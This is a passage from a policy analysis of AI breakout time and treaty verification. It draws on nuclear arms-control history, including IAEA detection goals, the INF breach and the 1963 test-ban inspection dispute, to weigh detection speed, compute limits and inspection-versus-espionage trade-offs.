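Meeting the target would also require governments to undo some existing AI progress. The author thought in September that full self-improvement was one to two years away at the current pace, and suggested deleting the weights of at least GPT-6 and Claude Mythos and Fable 5.1. A violator could still start from the best open-weight model, and the author put those models six to eight months behind. Adding that delay gives a range of about 18 to 32 months, so deletion alone might or might not reach two years. The actual delay would be shorter than this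 because the engineers who built the deleted models would remember how they did it.

The rest of the time would have to come from restricting chips. By the fivefold rule, stretching a one-year breakout to three years requires cutting the violator's compute to about a fifth, or to a ninth under Gan's weaker relationship. The cut would also have to last, because if compute then grew a hundredfold, as it does in Plan A, a breakout time of three years would fall to about six weeks.

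Despite these difficulties, the proposal makes its decisions in the right order, starting from how much warning governments need. It treats an estimate that is too long as a worse mistake than one that is too short, because setting the permitted level too low deprives people of some good models for a while, whereas setting it too high may mean the response comes too late. However, the proposal cannot provide a way to check that a given set of models and chips would really give governments two years.

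### The evidence behind the forecasts

Scenarios cannot provide that check either. The AI Futures Project defends them more modestly, arguing that writing out a policy in detail exposes contradictions and side effects that a summary would hide. Plan A does this well. Specifying how many chips exist in 2033 makes the problem of accumulated compute hard to miss, though a short proposal for a pause could easily omit it.

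Plan A's consistency does not make it likely. It assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, and Rodriguez and Cox report that its authors put the chance of anything like it happening at 5% to 20%. Plan A and its critics agree on how compute affects speed, but this isn't independent confirmation, because Forethought took the fivefold rule from the plan's authors.

The forecasters' own estimates have changed quickly. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the expected date of full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model did. About three months later, after faster progress than expected, the AI Futures Project moved a median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. This was partly because Kokotajlo now thought that an automated coder would need to complete tasks that take a person one year, rather than three, with an 80% success rate.

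A treaty with a two-year margin could not easily absorb revisions of this size, although forecasters should revise their estimates in response to evidence and the *Takeoff Forecast* carries a warning that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Iran's breakout estimate changed mostly because Iran had installed centrifuges or enriched more uranium, which inspectors could check. The AI forecasts moved by years even though the chips and models that a treaty would count were much the same immediately before and after each revision.

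Developers could replace some of the guesses with measurements. A company could give similar research teams different amounts of compute, or withhold its best models from some of them, and compare how fast they progress. These experiments would test the fivefold rule over perhaps a tenfold range and show how much today's models speed up research. Estimates for the thousandfold ranges and the behaviour of systems better than any yet built would still depend on judgement.

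## Arms-control experience with detection and response

Other countries can often reverse some of a nuclear violator's gains by removing its uranium or disabling its centrifuges. They may have no comparable remedy once a violator has trained an AI model and copied it, so detecting the violation while it is still under way matters a great deal.

### What a response can take back

A state that holds enough 60% uranium for one bomb and can do 5,060 separative work units (SWU) of enrichment a year is nine days from having the weapons-grade material. Diluting the stock to 3.67% would lengthen that to about four months. If the state shipped the uranium abroad and had to start again from natural uranium, it would need eleven months, or 22 if it also gave up half its centrifuges. Unlike the owner of a deleted model, the state cannot have kept a copy of what it gave up.

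Force is less dependable. American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and coerce it into negotiating its programme away had not succeeded by November 2026, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Still, destroying a state's centrifuges stops it from further enriching its remaining uranium, at least until it replaces the centrifuges.

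An unfinished training run is in roughly the same position. Suppose a violator needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and has 100,000 H100s running at half their nominal speed, so the run would take 116 days. On day 70 the other parties find out and cut the power. Developers regularly save the partly trained weights in case a machine fails, so the violator may well have a copy with 60% of the work done, but it still needs chips to finish. The remaining 40% would have taken another 46 days on the original cluster. On 1,000 hidden chips it would take nearly 13 years, unless better methods shortened it.

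If the power goes off on day 120 instead, the training run has already finished and the violator has the model. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fits in the memory of 13 H100s. The 1,000 hidden chips could hold about 75 copies, compared with more than 7,000 on the original cluster. The violator would still have the model after that cluster was shut down, but could use it far less.

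The reduction helps a lot against some dangers. A government that wanted thousands of AI researchers would lose 99% of them and struggle to train a successor. But the reduction does little to prevent an attack on a power company, because one copy may be enough to carry it out.

Other late responses leave the model in place and try to limit the harm. If companies are told what the model can do, they can fix the flaws it would exploit. A rival can restart its own development, as the leader does in Gan's model. Governments can impose penalties, and Daley suggests stricter inspections or suspending access to each other's markets as intermediate steps. Any of these might deter the next violator, but none restores the situation that existed before the run. The sixth assumption therefore holds for AI only until a usable model exists.

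### How soon the IAEA wants to know

The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives estimates of how long a state would take to turn each kind of nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. It also sets a goal for how soon inspectors should detect that a significant quantity is missing.

| Material | Time to turn it into bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
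| The same, as a pure oxide or similar compound | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same, still inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Natural uranium, or uranium enriched to below 20% | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The agency uses these goals mainly to decide how often to inspect. It can relax them for a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities.

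The goals are less strict than they may look. A state with plutonium metal could have its bomb parts ready about three weeks before the goal requires detection. The one-month goal was also longer than the breakout time of about a week that American officials gave for Iran from 2022. Nor does a goal guarantee access. By June 2026, the IAEA had gone a year without verifying Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, which has a one-month goal.

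The method is still useful for AI because it ties the speed of detection to the speed of the violation. The next table applies it to training runs, again assuming H100s running at half their nominal speed. The middle column uses the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 3.2 years |
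| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 116 days |
| 1,000,000 | 33 minutes | 12 days |

A large declared data centre could complete a training run above MIRI's limit within a few hours. Monthly visits would be useless against this, so Daley wants chips to produce verifiable records during training and inspectors to be able to quickly challenge anything suspicious. MIRI's limit is deliberately low, so a breach lasting a few hours would not necessarily be a disaster. But inspectors could not tell how many days they had to respond without knowing which run is dangerous.

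Goals for AI would need regular revision, unlike the IAEA's. If the compute needed fell sixfold in a year, a 116-day run would take about 19 days, and a monitoring system designed for the longer run would be too slow for the shorter one.

### Seeing it, believing it and answering it

Inspectors may see something long before governments act on it. The 1989 American assessment that Gan cites separates the tasks of collecting information, judging whether a violation matters, and having a countermeasure ready. Nuclear history has examples of trouble with all three.

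After the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949, American aircraft picked up radioactive particles, but analysts disagreed about whether these came from a weapon or some other man-made accident. President Truman seems to have kept doubting well after 1949 that the Soviet Union had the bomb. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, recounts this history in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), and expects that news of a comparable AI breakthrough might also spread slowly. There may be no single event to notice, because AI could improve gradually as companies and armed forces adopt it.

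Evidence of a forbidden training run would often be weaker than the radioactive dust from a nuclear test. An unexplained rise in a data centre's power use could mean a forbidden run, a new customer or a faulty meter. Even if a breach were proven, the parties might disagree about how much it mattered. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would exceed MIRI's limit by 20%, and few governments would risk a crisis over that. Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. This would save time, but a violator would also know how far it could go without facing those consequences.

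Russia's breach of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows what can happen when the first two tasks succeed and the third fails. The United States detected a banned Russian missile and publicly accused Russia in 2014. Russia denied it and kept the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

### The record up to 2023, and what has changed

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* mostly reviews how well inspectors have detected violations of past agreements. It covers agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) forces, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure and detected the few serious violations known to have been attempted.

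Catching three violations out of three is encouraging, but the sample is small. Inspectors with only an even chance of catching each violation would still catch all three one time in eight. The record also excludes any attempt that nobody noticed.

The IAEA's earlier, weaker inspection system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. The discovery that Iraq had come close to building a bomb while under inspection led governments to strengthen the system. Many states have since accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors ask to visit almost any location.

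Requiring a state to declare what it has is useful even if the state lies, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. When the IAEA investigated a suspected secret reactor in Syria, it examined Syria's large purchases of barite, a heavy mineral. Syria said the barite was for shielding hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping papers gave its purpose as acid filtration, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after the suspected reactor building was destroyed. The same lesson would apply directly to AI, because a country making false declarations about its chips, electricity use and training runs would have to keep several sets of records consistent with one another.

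Baker concluded that the foreseeable problems of verifying AI training could become as manageable as those of nuclear arms control, but only after extensive preparation. Researchers would have to develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing their owners' secrets. Governments would have to set up a limited verification system early, with the legal authority to expand it quickly. The strongest nuclear verification systems all began as weaker ones. The IAEA started with research reactors, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. By a rough calculation, inspecting AI data centres would cost no more than governments already accept for nuclear inspections.

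Work on the first preparation has since advanced enough that Harack and colleagues expect workable checks after a few years of serious effort. Daley cites a method that, in six narrowly defined tasks, measures and reduces how much secret information a check reveals. Nobody has shown that the method would protect a whole inspection system from a hostile government.

Other changes have made the problem harder. Baker considered training that uses thousands of specialised chips, whereas MIRI's later proposal has to cover groups of more than sixteen chips. Models can also gain abilities after training by reasoning for longer, so records of training runs are less useful to inspectors than they were in 2023.

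The gradual approach may now be too slow as well. A group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for monitoring a complete nuclear test ban. Daley values this as proof that joint technical work can come before a political agreement, but thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises. In April 2026, about 60 researchers and arms-control professionals spent two days working with data on past agreements. Wan, Miars and colleagues used the event to study how to measure verification intensity (*Trust but Quantify*, 2026).

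Past treaties only partly support Wan and colleagues' starting principle that an agreement is only as strong as its ability to verify compliance. The first treaties limiting American and Soviet missiles relied on satellites, with no inspections on the ground, and both countries mostly complied. New START had one of the best verification systems, but it expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House attributes this mainly to the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's nuclear build-up.

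### When inspection looks like spying

Better inspection can also make an agreement harder to reach. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this to explain why arms control is so rare. A state will not limit its weapons unless it can see whether its rival is doing the same. But whatever it sees could help it win a later war, so the rival has a reason to keep inspectors out. The two can make a deal if a little access is enough to show compliance and reveals nothing else of importance. But one state may need more access than the other can safely give if inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side.

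Daley applies this to an inspector checking whether a training run stayed below a limit. The inspector might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers would also show how fast the inspected country could gather compute in an emergency, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

The fear is stronger when the planned response is an attack. A list of data centres accurate enough to support a breakout estimate is also accurate enough to use for choosing targets. Iran already objects to inspections on these grounds, and a country that accepted a plan for destroying data centres after a violation would have the same worry from the start.

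States have sometimes accepted such risks. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and nearly every country has disclosed its nuclear energy sites. Baker takes this as a sign that concerns about secrecy are manageable. Daley is less confident, because AI improves the analysis of whatever inspectors collect. A series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite images and hiring records. A government would have to consider what its rival could infer with current AI systems and what it might infer from the same stored data with better systems in five years.

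Daley expects a feedback loop in which a government that fears spying releases less information, its rival becomes less sure that it is complying and asks for more access, and the fear of spying grows. His main remedy is a property he calls filterability. The monitoring equipment should separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what left the site. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state. The feedback loop is also untested, since there is no AI agreement in which to observe it, but it is a good reason to doubt that better sensors will automatically make agreement easier.

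Daley calls the comparison with arms control "methodological, not strategic". Arms control's methods for thinking about access, secrecy and doubt apply to AI, but its reasons for restraint may not. Some Cold War agreements worked partly because each side accepted that it could not escape the other's weapons. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leading country would have little reason to give its rival useful warning. Daley therefore limits his argument to a world in which neither side expects a short lead to last. Even then, he considers a modest bargain in which the two countries would declare large training runs in advance but not cap what they build.

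### Who would respond

Some of the confusion about nuclear lessons comes from mixing two kinds of verification, which *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) separates. The IAEA checks that the nuclear material inside a country stays in civilian use. In arms control, states agree on limits and then check each other. These checks can be as intrusive as the inspections under the INF Treaty or can rely entirely on distant sensors, as the test ban's monitoring network does. Panda and McKeon complain that writers on AI often switch between the two kinds of verification without noticing.

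The two settings allow different responses to a violation. Breakout time became prominent in the first, where an international agency monitored Iran and much stronger countries stood ready to act. A pause between the United States and China would belong to the second. No stronger country could make either of them give up its chips, and bombing the other's data centres could start a major war. The most likely response is to leave the agreement and race, and the threat of this may deter a violation but would not reverse one. A treaty among major powers that also restrained smaller countries would need both kinds of verification, and probably a separate breakout estimate for each.

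The sceptics disagree about how much of the nuclear model to keep. At a Federation of American Scientists meeting of more than 60 specialists in February 2026, participants doubted that anyone could create a full AI equivalent of the nuclear non-proliferation system. Several preferred to begin with voluntary commitments, small agreements and regular talks. In his paper for the meeting, Panda adds that states have always monopolised the nuclear material in weapons programmes, while private companies make and distribute most compute. He also notes that non-nuclear states got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament in return for their restraint. He thinks a similar bargain for AI would be hard to find.

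Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. Her three concerns are who gives the orders, how safety works and what the Manhattan Project framing encourages. She finds the comparison partly useful for understanding who gives the orders. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But the harm from a model comes later, through the people who misuse it.

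Gibbons quotes Panda and Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in Foreign Affairs that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. Public release is the hardest case for a response, because governments could punish the company but thousands of people might already have the weights. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. That priority also makes sense for a breakout agreement, because a government that cannot stop one of its own companies from releasing a model can hardly promise another country that it will.

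The Center for Humane Technology, which is more optimistic about international agreements, argues that nuclear rivals could agree on limits largely because engineers built the technology to verify them. It wants similar technology built for AI. Panda and McKeon accept that missing technology has held verification back, but say that politics has been the main obstacle. Satellites made the early missile treaties possible, which supports the Center's view, while the long dispute over nuclear test inspections supports Panda and McKeon's.

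### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two governments discussed sending inspectors to examine suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. They never reached agreement, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

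A hypothetical example shows why there was no scientific basis for choosing between the two numbers. Suppose instruments record 20 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors visit the sites of some of them, chosen at random. Their chance of visiting the site of at least one secret test depends on how many tests the violator carries out.

| Secret tests among the 20 tremors | Chance with three inspections | Chance with seven inspections |
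|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 2 | 28% | 59% |
| 5 | 60% | 92% |

Three inspections may be enough for a government that thinks one secret test would make little difference but five would matter, while seven are too few for a government that cannot tolerate even one. Seismologists can estimate the number of tremors, but they cannot say how many missed tests a country should accept. Daley likewise concludes from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification that evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions and politicians choose among them.

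Opponents of an agreement can also exploit uncertainty about detection. A state could muffle a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. How well this would work depended on the rock, the difficulty of digging the cavity and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of the test ban assumed that all of this would be easy for a violator, while supporters stressed how hard it was and how badly a violator would fare if caught. Daley expects similar arguments about how large a secret AI run inspectors must be able to find, and how quickly. Some of the objections will be sound, and others will come from people who would oppose any agreement.

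AI is closer to the first row of the table than to the last. A violator of an AI agreement may need only one successful training run, while a state developing new weapons usually needs several tests, each of which gives inspectors another chance to detect the work.

When breakout time is uncertain, a government must also judge how likely its response is to come too late. Suppose its advisers see a 20% chance that a rival could break out in four months, a 30% chance that it would need nine months and a 50% chance that it would need two years. Suppose also that inspectors would take five months to confirm a violation and the response would take another five. The chance of responding too late would be 50%. If better monitoring cut detection to one month, that chance would fall to 20%. Even instant detection would not help in the four-month case, because the response alone takes five months.

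A government that insisted on being safe even in the worst case would therefore reject this agreement, however good the inspectors were. Panda and McKeon warn against judging verification this way, though they acknowledge that governments find it hard to ignore the worst case when the stakes are high, as Americans did when they feared a Soviet first strike. The agreement should instead be compared with having none, in which case the same rival could break out just as fast and nobody would be inspecting its data centres.

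The warning has limits, because a 20% chance of being too late might be intolerable if being too late once meant a permanent loss of control. In that case, the government would do better to ask for fewer chips or a lower permitted level of AI than for more inspectors. Daley proposes that independent teams test possible ways of cheating, using assumptions both sides have accepted beforehand, and publish their conclusions with the range of uncertainty. This could help the two governments agree on the 20% estimate, but they would still have to decide whether to accept that risk.
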